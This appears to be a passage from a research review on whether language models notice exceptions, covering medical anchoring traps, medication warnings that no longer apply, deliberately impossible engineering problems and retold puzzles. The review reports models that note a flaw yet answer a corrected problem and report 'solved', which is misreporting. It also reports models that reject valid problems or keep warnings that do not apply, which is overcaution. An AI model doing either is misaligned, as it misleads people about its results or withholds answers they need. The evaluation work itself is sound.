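A high trap rate also doesn't always mean a model is worse at diagnosis. GPT-5's trap rate is 9 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5's, yet both found the new diagnosis in 29% of the pairs they could be trapped on. When they were wrong, GPT-5 repeated its earlier diagnosis more often. A weak model whose guesses are scattered over 49 diseases will seldom repeat a diagnosis, so it gets a low trap rate even if it misses the change between cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did find the new diagnosis less often than GPT-5, at 20%, but one model isn't enough to establish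 a trend.

Tests of newer models mostly point the other way. The strongest models in MedEinst date from 2025, and Adewuyi and colleagues tested several later ones on their own cases:

| Model | Ordinary cases solved | Altered version failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5 | 55% | 50% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 26% |

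These failure rates count any wrong answer to the altered case, which is stricter than Chen and colleagues' definition. On that basis, GPT-5 failed 71% of its altered cases in MedEinst. The drop from that to GPT-5.4's 26% doesn't measure progress, because the cases are different and the MedEinst ones are near-ties by design. Within the table, though, stronger models fail less often.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Reviewers found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 reviews of reasoning by 17 models, and the most common cognitive bias was anchoring, which means holding on to an early impression. Error rates ranged from 1.7% for GLM 5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. The cases had no planted exceptions, so the low rates don't show how those models would handle one.

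### An agent that looks for the exception

Chen and colleagues also built ECR-Agent, which makes a model check the evidence for each diagnosis before choosing one. It runs on Qwen3-32B and has two main parts.

The reasoning part first lists five likely diagnoses and, separately, the facts of the case, marking each fact as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical databases for findings that would distinguish the five diagnoses, and looks for those findings in the patient's notes. Each diagnosis gains points for findings that match it and loses points for findings that conflict with it or that should be there but aren't. A final step weighs these scores against the model's first impression.

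The memory part draws on 853 training cases. When the agent gets one wrong, GPT-5 gives it feedback, for up to three rounds. The agent saves its successful reasoning, builds up a summary of each disease, and uses both on new patients.

| Version | Ordinary cases solved | Both cases solved | Trap rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| With the reasoning part | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% |
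| With reasoning and memory | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

The reasoning part and the memory both seem to help, but with different things. When the model alone solved the ordinary case in a pair, it also solved the altered case 29% of the time. The reasoning part raised this to 36%. Adding memory left it at 35%, so the gain from memory came from solving more ordinary cases. The trap rate still fell, because the agent more often replaced the old diagnosis with a different wrong one.

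Memory may also help partly through familiarity with the dataset, since the training cases cover the same 49 diseases and come from the same source as the test cases. Chen and colleagues did not test the plain model with the same 853 examples. They also tested the reasoning part only as a whole, so their results don't show how much the search, the scoring and the list of facts each contributed.

The agent correctly changed its diagnosis of the young man with chest pain to pulmonary embolism, but some of its reasons were bad. It counted the lack of a scan as evidence against a collapsed lung, although there was no scan showing an embolism either. It also wrongly assumed that the earlier clot ruled out a collapsed lung.

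Two other agent systems, in which several copies of a model discuss the case, did badly. With Qwen3-32B, they solved 30% and 32% of the ordinary cases, compared with 40% for the model alone. Chen and colleagues say that discussion reinforces the shared bias, but the trap rates were 40% and 42%, slightly below the single model's 43%, so the clearer damage was to ordinary diagnosis.

### Warnings that no longer apply

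A familiar rule can also make a model too cautious. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models on rules about which drugs are unsafe for which patients. Under one rule, older adults should take less tramadol, a painkiller, if their kidney function is below 30 millilitres per minute. In one question, the patient is 73 and has a kidney function of 52, so the rule doesn't apply.

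Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the value of 52 and wrote that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose. It then cited a general concern about tramadol and weak kidneys and chose tramadol as its final answer. This false alarm resembles the atmospheric cases where a model judged a formula invalid and used it anyway. In 86% of the cases where models wrongly kept a warning, they also mentioned the changed patient information.

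| Model | Correct when a warning applies | Correct when it does not | Both members of a pair correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 78% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 62% | 38% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 35% | 21% |
| Average of 28 models | 58% | 37% | 20% |

Some of the difference between the first two columns may come from the question format. When a warning no longer applies, the right answer is often "none of the above", but asking which drug needs a lower dose suggests that one of them does. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not have this difficulty, which is another reason to doubt that stronger models are more rigid.

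Medical training didn't fix the imbalance. MedGemma 27B scored about 22 points higher than Gemma 3 27B, a general model from the same family, in both situations, so the gap between the two situations stayed at around 43 points.

### From adults to children, and from people to animals

All of these tests change a detail about one patient. Applying adult practice to a child, or human medicine to a dog, is closer to moving a method between fields. It is also harder to measure, because a wrong answer about a child can have many causes.

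A matched pair of questions, one about an adult and one about a child, would help isolate the error. Suppose a drug's dose is 500 mg for adults and 10 mg per kilogram of body weight for children. The right dose for a 12 kg child is 120 mg. An answer of 500 mg would suggest that the model had used the adult dose, while 12 mg would suggest an arithmetic error. The researcher would also have to confirm that the model answers the adult question correctly.

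Hou and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to testing this problem, but only four of its questions involve a drug that is unsafe for children but acceptable for adults, or the reverse. That is too few for a meaningful rate. On all paediatric questions with changed patient information, average accuracy was 43% for medical models, 47% for general open models and 55% for proprietary ones. These figures don't measure how many of the errors came from treating a child as an adult.

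General tests of paediatrics provide even less evidence of how often models carry over adult practice. *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (Zhu, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, with thinking off where a model had that setting. Qwen3-235B answered more than 90% of the easiest single-answer exam questions correctly and 89% of the hardest. On written answers about real cases, the average score was only about 0.54 out of 1. The questions have no adult counterparts, so neither the high scores nor the low ones measure this error.

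Even studies that classify errors may use categories that are too broad. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), which compares models with pharmacists at checking prescriptions, has a category for drugs that don't suit the patient. That one category covers children, older people, pregnant or breastfeeding women, and patients with liver or kidney disease.

There is some evidence of a similar mistake with very old patients. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians explained their ratings of models' advice on hospital patients, and 66 of 387 explanations mentioned age. The advice met only 3% of the criteria concerned. One reviewer complained that a model had not considered that the patient was 91. Reviewers are more likely to mention age when a model has overlooked it, so the 3% does not measure how often models make this mistake. In some cases the model had also mixed up the patient, for instance by describing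 a 91-year-old as 45, which is a different mistake from giving a very old patient the usual adult treatment.

*PetQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' answers with those of vets on real questions about dogs and cats from a Korean website. GPT-4.1 agreed most closely with the vets on text-only questions, with a factuality score of 0.57 out of 1. The vets' answers are an imperfect standard, since an expert who checked 100 of them found 85 correct.

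If knowledge of human medicine misled models about animals, models with extra training in it might do worse, but the results are mixed. The text-only version of MedGemma 27B scored 0.55, compared with 0.52 for Gemma 3 27B, but the version that also reads images scored 0.50. General accuracy on pets can't show whether human medicine misled the models, because a model can be wrong about a dog for other reasons.

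*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the passages cited in a veterinary answer support its claims. It splits the answer into separate claims and rates each from 1 to 5 by the harm it could do if wrong. A level 5 claim counts about 50 times as much as a level 1 claim. If an answer makes one claim at each of these two levels and only the level 1 claim has support, it scores 2%, whereas simple counting would give 50%.

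Gemini 3.6 Flash, the strongest model tested as a judge, agreed well with veterinary experts on which claims had support, with a correlation of 0.80. But by design, the method doesn't measure whether a claim is true. An answer could get full marks for recommending a dose for a cat and accurately quoting a human study that supports the number.

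## Engineering problems made impossible by one changed value

In the cases so far, a different method or diagnosis gave the right answer where the usual one failed. But an engineering problem can have no right answer because it describes something that cannot happen. An engineer might ask, for example, how a beam behaves under a load greater than it can carry. A formula will often still produce a number, but the correct response is to point out that the problem is flawed.

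In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 language models 30 matched pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid version, which has a solution, and a flawed version, in which one changed value or statement makes the described situation impossible. Two independent programs solved every valid problem, and their answers had to agree to one part in a million. The prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed, and each model ended its reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A model counted as rejecting a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or left out a required answer.

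### A beam on ground that cannot pull

In one pair, a steel beam 7.8 metres long lies on the ground, carrying a load of 130 kilonewtons near the middle and another of 510 kilonewtons 1.6 metres from the right end. The heavier load pushes the right end down and tips the left end up.

The usual method treats the ground as a row of springs attached to the beam. Each spring pushes up where the beam sinks and pulls down where it rises. With the stiffness values in the problem, the method gives a rise of 0.92 mm at the left end. But real ground can only push, so the method is valid only if the whole beam stays in contact with the ground.

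The replacement removes the springs under the raised part, but the length of that part depends on the shape of the beam, which depends on that length. An engineer can guess where contact begins, solve for the section still on the ground, and adjust the guess until the beam just touches the ground at that point. The calculation puts the start of contact 2.15 metres from the left end. That end rises by 3.49 mm, almost four times as much as with attached springs.

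The valid version includes a gauge reading of 3.49 mm upward at the left end. The flawed version changes only that reading, to 2.84 mm downward. Neither method gives a downward movement, so the reading contradicts the rest of the description.

Four models each handled the flawed version differently. GPT-6-Astra calculated the 3.49 mm, pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also noted the contradiction but returned the 3.49 mm solution and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as proof that the left end had stayed on the ground, and used the method for a beam in full contact. Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the gauge reading.

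### Wrong answers to the valid problems

The 30 pairs consist of six versions each of five designs. Every design combines two regimes that textbooks often treat separately.

| Design | What the calculation has to combine | What makes the flawed version impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam over two spans with a sunken middle support | Temporary and permanent bending | The load is greater than the beam can carry |
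| Beam on ground that cannot pull | Parts in contact and parts in the air | The gauge contradicts the uplift |
| Curved strip, clamped at both ends and pushed in the middle | Symmetric and lopsided bending | The strip is too flat to snap through |
| Spinning turbine disk | Temporary and permanent stretching | The disk would burst below the stated speed |
| Disk fitted tightly onto a shaft | A closed fit and an open one | The fit is called tight after a test that loosened it |

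Yang and Wang measured ordinary ability with another 25 valid problems of the same designs. Scores ranged from 0 to 25. On a separate set of 52 single-topic problems, 11 of the 13 models tested solved at least 45, so that set barely distinguished between them.

Five models in the middle solved between 13 and 19 of the 25 problems. Yang and Wang describe this group's wrong answers as mostly recognisable textbook shortcuts, methods that handle one regime and ignore the other. Their counts support this only for Sonnet 5, where 7 of 12 failures matched a known shortcut. The other four models had 33 failures in total, including some timeouts, and only 2 matched. Yang and Wang picked most of the designs because Sonnet 5 had failed trial versions of them, which may have raised its count.

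Four of Sonnet 5's seven shortcuts concerned the curved strip, which snaps to the other side when pushed hard enough. The shortcut describes the strip's changing shape with a single smooth curve. In one trial problem, it gave the snapping force to within 0.3% but was 68% off for the bending moment at the clamps. An engineer who checked only the force against an experiment would have good reason to trust the method and would then get the bending moment wrong.

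### Solving and rejecting are different skills

The table shows the first results, from the end of September 2026. The models worked without tools, and with reasoning effort set to high where possible. The fourth column counts only pairs in which the model solved the valid version.

| Model | Extra valid problems solved, of 25 | Flawed versions rejected, of 30 | Flawed versions rejected where the valid one was solved | False alarms, of 30 |
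| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 25 of 26 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 26 of 28 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 16 of 18 | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 27 of 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 22 of 29 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 17 of 20 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 10 of 19 | 4 |
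| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | – | 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 5 of 25 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 1 of 16 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | – | 0 |

Models that solve more problems generally reject more flawed versions (rank correlation 0.70), but with large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed versions, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. Lack of ability can't explain why Opus 4.8 rejected so few, because it accepted 20 of the 25 flawed versions whose valid counterparts it had solved.

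The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected a third of the flawed versions, a larger share than Opus 4.8 did, but it also rejected nearly half of the valid ones. The only reason it gave for any rejection was the difficulty of calculating by hand. The other 13 models correctly rejected flawed versions 279 times and named the actual flaw in 275 of those cases.

Naming the flaw is good evidence, but a model could have been suspicious of a problem for a superficial reason. Yang and Wang's second paper, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), reports a weakness in their first set of problems. Given one flawed and one valid problem, the size of the key value alone was enough to identify the flawed one 94 to 100% of the time.

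They removed this cue from a new set of beam and disk problems, where the same guess does about as well as chance. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol still rejected all 70 flawed problems, including some only 0.01% beyond the physical limit, and none of the 70 valid ones. The strongest models evidently calculate the limit.

### Stating the flaw and reporting success

In the first study, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it answered a corrected problem and reported "solved".

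Eight of the 11 replies ignored the contradictory gauge reading, as Fable 5.1 did above. In two others, Opus 5 replaced an impossible load with the greatest load the beam could carry. In the eleventh, Fable 5.1 treated a supposedly tight fit as loose. The twelfth reply, from Opus 5, gave a number that doesn't correspond to any possible state of the beam.

Older models more often missed the flaw or misread it. In 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 made a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Haiku 4.5 made no visible check in 21 of the problems. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses. In 5 of those 8, it still gave numbers for the impossible state, much like the models that called an atmospheric formula invalid and then used it.

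Two language models sorted the replies into these categories, and a third settled their disagreements. No human engineer checked the result. The evidence for the 11 corrected problems is stronger than that for the older models, because Yang and Wang also found that the numbers in each reply matched the solution of the corrected problem. Still, most of the 11 come from the beam with the gauge, where ignoring one reading is an obvious way to make the problem solvable. Other kinds of flaw might produce a different pattern.

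Whether these replies are errors depends on who uses them. An engineer who reads Fable 5.1's reply gets the right uplift for the beam as described, plus a warning that the gauge reading conflicts with it. Gauges can stick or be connected backwards, so many engineers would find this more useful than a bare "cannot solve".

The correction is also a guess about which fact is wrong. If the gauge is right, the ground or the loads must differ from the description, and the answer of 3.49 mm doesn't apply to the real beam. The guess is riskier with an overloaded beam. Replacing the load with the greatest one the beam can carry makes the question answerable, but someone who plans to apply the larger load mainly needs to know that the beam will collapse.

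Software that passes results from one calculation to the next would get "solved" all 11 times if it read only the status. The correction was in a separate field for reasons in six of the replies, where a better program could check for it, but only in the text in the other five.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale for mathematics. It asks models to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. A model gets three points for identifying the statement as false, two for openly changing it or admitting that it has no proof, one for changing it silently, and none for claiming to have proved it. Fable 5.1's reply about the gauge would probably earn two or three points on this scale, whereas Yang and Wang count it as a failure to reject.

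GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in 168 responses to the August 2026 version of the benchmark. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91. Gemini 4 Argon scored between 40% and 54% from August to October, below the 67% a model would get by always declining. Since every statement in this benchmark is false, it can't measure false alarms.

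Models also answer questions after noticing that they lack the information they need. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found this with mathematics problems that omit a necessary condition. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 model with thinking on noticed the missing information in 78% of cases but declined to answer in only 64%, even after training on such questions.

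### Letting the model answer "flawed"

The status "cannot solve" fits poorly when a model has just solved a corrected version of the problem, so Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with the status "flawed" instead. They also asked the models to name the type of defect and give a reason. The prompt still did not tell the models to check for flaws. Each model also repeated the original test over the same period. The arrows point from the original format to the new one.

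| Model | Pairs | Flawed versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejection rose significantly in every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses, so the new format may prompt models to check for flaws as well as report them.

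Every model except Opus 5 solved fewer valid problems, though these losses are less certain than the gains. Even if no problem had gone from unsolved to solved, a loss of five would have a p-value of about 0.06, so none of the three losses is significant on its own. False alarms rose from none to two for both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which accounts for only a few of the lost solutions. Most of the rest were wrong answers. The new format had no net benefit for Sonnet 5.5.

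The retest also showed that these scores can be unstable. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, then only 12 a day or so later with the same prompt and the same model name. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its behaviour varies that much. The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 in the first table almost disappeared, and small differences between other models in that table may not last either.

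Explicitly telling the model to check the problem also works. On nine of the pairs, Yang and Wang combined this instruction with the "flawed" status, and rejections rose from 1 to 9 for Opus 4.8 and from 0 to 8 for Sonnet 5. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) introduced *PCBench*, a set of flawed problems, and found that most of 15 earlier models relied on explicit prompts in a similar way.

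Warnings helped much less on the atmospheric problems, where a model still had to supply the correct formula, than on these, where it only had to reject the problem. But the warning also led five of the 14 models to raise more false alarms, up to 3 on the nine valid versions. GPT-5.5 had already rejected all nine flawed versions without the warning, and with it the number of pairs it got entirely right fell from 7 to 4.

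### Asking only whether the design is possible

The second paper tests more directly whether models can recognise the impossible designs they accept. In October 2026, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together solved 59 of 60 valid beam problems but rejected only 3 of 60 flawed ones. When asked separately for a beam's collapse load, they were typically within about 0.01%, yet they accepted loads that were 10 to 30% too high.

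In one case, the beam could carry 1.701 times its reference load, but the problem specified a load of 2.211 times the reference. Opus 5 wrote that the load was greater than the beam could carry. It then gave the bending moment that would remain after unloading and reported "solved".

Yang and Wang then wrote new problems and asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 correctly answered no for all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash for all 20 it received, with no false alarms. When Opus 5 was asked for a full answer to the same 40, it accepted 21. In 15 of those replies, it either stated that the design was beyond the limit or gave a limit below the stated value. Asking the yes-or-no question first is probably the safest way to use such a model, although nobody has yet tested this as a routine check.

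The reason the full request changes the outcome is unclear. Each beam problem asks four questions but allows only one status for all of them, and three of the questions have valid answers even if the beam would collapse. A model that responds "cannot solve" has to withhold those three answers, so it might accept the impossible load to give them. Giving each answer its own status raised Opus 5's rejections on the original beams from 3 of 20 to 14 of 20, which supports this explanation.

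Other results count against the idea that models accept impossible loads to keep their valid answers. Rewording the rule for when to decline was enough on its own to raise the figure from 3 to 10, and separate statuses gave no consistent benefit on new problems. If the idea were right, models should also accept impossible loads more often when they have more valid answers to keep. Opus 5 accepted them less often, rejecting 14 of 20 flawed beams when the problem had no other questions and 18 of 20 when it had three.

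An ambiguity in the problems explains some of the acceptances. The two spans have different strengths, and the original text does not specify which strength applies where they meet. Standard theory uses the weaker one, but 14 of the 20 flawed beams could carry their loads if the stronger one applied. Yang and Wang added the standard rule to the text and stated that all values were exact. Opus 5 then rejected 5 of the 20 problems instead of none. In 13 of the 15 it still accepted, it wrote that the load was too great.

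Opus 5 rejected about as many problems with a tool for running Python code as without it. For 22 of the 28 flawed problems it accepted, its own code printed a limit lower than the load or speed stated in the problem.

### False alarms under different conditions

Most models in the second paper raised no false alarms in the ordinary test, but GPT-6-Luna rejected 18 of 38 valid problems. It also rejected 29 of 38 flawed ones (76%), so its rejections are some evidence of a flaw, but much weaker evidence than that rate alone would lead a reader to expect. When Yang and Wang asked it only whether a disk could reach the stated speed, it raised no false alarms and rejected 14 of 20 impossible disks.

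Raising the penalty for wrong answers helped one model and hurt another. Yang and Wang told models that a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "cannot solve" would score zero. Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 flawed disk problems to rejecting all 18, with no false alarms, but Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 valid beam problems.

False alarms can be common in other fields. *PhysDox* (2026) tested whether models could judge plans for measuring signals from the human body, such as heart rate. On average, four model variants wrongly found fault with 21% of 232 valid plans, and with 14% when they had tools. These figures include plans that a model marked as having only a minor issue, so they can't be compared directly with outright rejections of a beam or a disk.

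## Whether models follow surface likeness or shared structure

The descriptions of a beam that can carry its load and a beam that collapses under it may differ by only one number. A model that chose its method by how a problem is worded would treat the two alike. It would also struggle with a problem worded unlike any it has seen, even if the problem needs a method it knows well.

Researchers test whether a model follows surface likeness or shared structure by altering known problems in two ways. A *retelling* changes the wording but keeps the structure (the relations that determine the answer), so the old method should still work. A *look-alike* keeps most of the wording but changes the structure, so the old method should fail. The outside versions in the atmospheric tests and the altered medical histories were look-alikes. A model that matches problems by structure, in the sense of Gentner's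 theory of analogy, should do well on both retellings and look-alikes.

### Cars retold as knapsacks

*Constraint programming* is a way to solve scheduling problems and puzzles. A person writes down the unknowns, the values they can take and the rules they must obey, and a program called a solver searches for a solution. For Sudoku, the unknowns are the 81 cells, the values are the digits 1 to 9, and the rules forbid repeats in any row, column or box. It is often hard to translate a problem described in ordinary language into this form.

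Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, gave this task to three language models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. The problems were Sudoku and ten others from CSPLib, a public collection. Each problem came in its original wording, in a new setting, and in the new setting with a distracting sentence added. Each model had one attempt at each version. The table shows how many of the 11 formulations represented the intended problem, whether or not the code ran.

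| Language model | Original wording | New setting | New setting with distraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

In the car sequencing problem, a factory has to build a set number of each type of car without overloading any workstation. All three models formulated it correctly. Pellegrino and Mauro then retold it as a problem about a company that assembles knapsacks with various accessories, and all three models made the same mistake. Their formulations set one total for all knapsacks instead of a number for each type, so a schedule that made only the simplest knapsack could satisfy that total. The sentence about quantities is vague in both versions, so the models probably supplied the missing detail for cars from memory.

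Of the 30 formulations that had been correct, 8 became incorrect in the new settings. Five of those eight came from two problems, car sequencing and scheduling secret shoppers. Pellegrino and Mauro had also cut some calculations they considered redundant from the secret-shopper problem, which may have made it harder. On the other nine problems, only 3 of 25 correct formulations became incorrect.

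The distracting sentences caused more errors, but some of those errors are debatable. Every model correctly formulated the Sudoku retelling, which placed queens with nine kinds of garment on a chessboard. When a distracting sentence added a request to maximise the number of garments on the board, all three wrote an optimisation problem, which counted as wrong because Sudoku only requires a valid arrangement. In another problem, a coordinator wanted teams of scientists to be as interdisciplinary as possible. All three models added a rule for this and were marked wrong, although many coordinators would have expected the rule. The fall from 22 correct formulations to 10 therefore partly reflects how literally the models took the user's wishes.

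All three models still succeeded on two problems after both changes. One is to order the twelve musical notes so that every interval between neighbours is different, and the retelling turned the notes into DNA samples. The other is to fill a square grid so that each symbol appears once per row and column, with an extra algebraic rule. Its retelling was about delivery drones, but every model still recognised the grid as what mathematicians call a Latin square. Two models also succeeded on a third problem, about sequences of +1 and −1. These three problems account for eight of the ten successes in the last column, and all three texts contained explicit mathematics. A formula gives the structure directly, so the model has less to work out from the story.

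### Probability puzzles in disguise

Newer models also lose accuracy on retellings. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with thinking on and off. Scores were nearly perfect on well-known probability puzzles, with one exception, but fell by over 20% on average on retellings of the same puzzles. The worst results mostly came from models with thinking off.

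Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability*, give the full set of altered puzzles. In one, a basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man who can tell the colour by touch with 85% accuracy picks an apple at random and says it is green. The chance that he is right is 39%, not the tempting 85%, because red apples are so common that most of the apples he calls green are red. If he tested every apple once, he would on average call 5.1 of the green ones green (85% of 6) and 8.1 of the red ones green (15% of 54), so only 5.1 of the 13.2 apples he called green would be green. The same calculation solves a famous puzzle about a witness who reports the colour of a taxi.

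Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise. Avena and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the test, because those models may have recalled the answer. But recognising the taxi problem when it is reworded to be about a basket of apples is the skill that matters for a researcher. A model that finds the right precedent under new wording has followed the structure, even if it then recalls the rest.

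Not every study finds losses this large. Ran and colleagues found no detectable change when they reworded atmospheric problems or gave them new numbers. But their rewrites kept the scientific setting, so they were milder than replacing taxis with apples.

### A Monty Hall puzzle in which switching loses

The same set of probability problems includes a look-alike of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the classic version, a car is behind one of three doors and sheep (usually goats) are behind the others. A contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a sheep, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times in three, because the first choice is right only one time in three and the host can always find a sheep to show.

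In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which a billionaire has lost and will pay a great deal to get back. The host knows where the car is but doesn't know that one sheep is special. The host opens a door at random from those that hide a sheep and that the contestant did not choose. It turns out to be the ordinary sheep. Suppose this game is played 600 times:

| First choice | Games | Games in which the host shows the ordinary sheep | Winning move in those games |
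| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden sheep | 200 | 200 | Stay |
| Ordinary sheep | 200 | 0 | – |
| Car | 200 | 100 | Switch |

The host shows the ordinary sheep in 300 games. Staying wins 200 of them and switching wins 100, so the contestant should stay.

The usual answer assumes that the host never reveals the prize. Here the host avoids the car, which is no longer the prize, and must reveal the golden sheep whenever the contestant has picked the ordinary one. Seeing the ordinary sheep is therefore evidence that the golden one is behind the chosen door. If the host instead opened one of the other two doors at random, without using any knowledge of what was behind them, and happened to show the ordinary sheep, staying and switching would be equally good.

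Several models answered "switch", but Avena and colleagues don't report how many, and this is only one puzzle. The average drop of over 20% that they report also seems to include this puzzle, so a small part of the drop may come from a change in structure.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles with look-alikes that contain no trick, so the plain answer is the right one. Nine models averaged 84.9% accuracy on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. They looked for a clever interpretation in about half of the look-alikes. Overall accuracy ranged from 58.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the strongest model had much less trouble than the average suggests.

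Changing the structure of a problem can also make it harder, which confounds the comparison. The hard edits in *MATH-Perturb* (2025) remove a symmetry or some other property that the original solution needs, but they also use more complicated mathematical objects. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) avoids the added difficulty by making famous puzzles trivial. Every model tested still did much better on the original puzzles than on the trivial versions, so difficulty can't explain the result.

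### How much of this is memory?

The obvious explanation is that models have memorised famous problems along with their answers. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in eleven models. It tested them on 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles, each altered so that the solution changed. The models often confidently repeated the old solution or justified their answer with reasoning that no longer fitted the puzzle.

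Two of the other studies tested memory more directly by showing models the beginning of a text and asking for the rest. In *The Riddle Riddle*, models saw the first 40% of each riddle and reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more genuine ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across only nine models. A stronger model may be better at both remembering and reasoning.

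Pellegrino and Mauro found that their models could complete the descriptions of four to six of the 11 problems, depending on the model. A new setting hurt performance only slightly more on those problems than on the others, whereas the gap should have been large if memory explained the failures. Counting each model separately, 9 of 13 correct formulations stayed correct in the new setting when the model could complete the description, and 13 of 17 did when it could not. Car sequencing fits the memory explanation well, since every model could complete its description and every model failed the retold version. But every model could also complete the description of Sudoku, and they all recognised or solved it when it was retold as a chess game.

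*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* describes retelling the trivial versions as well, which better separates errors caused by memory from an inability to reason. If a model fails a trivial version in the famous wording but solves it in new wording, it can evidently do the reasoning, and the familiar wording must have caused the failure.

Memorised text is probably a smaller problem in research than in puzzles, because the Monty Hall problem appears in many books and web pages, whereas a scientist's description of their own experiment is usually new. But a model can misuse a familiar method without having memorised the problem. The atmospheric problems had new numbers, and models still used the familiar formula outside the range where it holds. They had overlearned the formula, so retelling the problem wouldn't stop them from misusing it.

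### Cars inspired by pickles

Models look much better when the task is to borrow an idea from another field. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven language models to invent product features. Half of the people received a product and a random source of inspiration, such as a backpack and a cactus, and had to turn a property of the source into a feature of the product. The other half started from an unmet need of the product's users. The models did both tasks.

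People and models each contributed half of the 1,400 ideas for the 100 pairings of product and source. The first author scored each idea from 1, for copying only the source's appearance, to 5, for using a mechanism or principle. Most of the models' ideas scored near the top, and most of the people's scored near the bottom. Inspired by a pickle, many people proposed a car with bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. For the cactus, people suggested thorns to deter thieves, and a model suggested fins that collect water from the air.

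One author did all the scoring, so the study did not measure how far another judge would agree. A separate test found a difference in the same direction, but a tiny one. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly the words in each idea evoke the senses and bodily movement. With a source of inspiration, people's ideas scored 3.11 and models' ideas 3.07. Without one, people's ideas scored 3.02 and models' ideas 3.08.

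A model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and more than a thousand other people then rated them. They found the models' ideas more original, more useful and more worth investing in than people's, but less feasible. The random source raised the originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 out of 5. The models gained nothing overall, although the two strongest, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, did gain when the source was very different from the product.

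The models' preference for mechanisms depends partly on their instructions. When Liu and colleagues asked several models to answer like an artist who notices appearances, their answers included green cars too. When asked to answer like a lazy person, the models gave shorter ideas that were still mostly structural.

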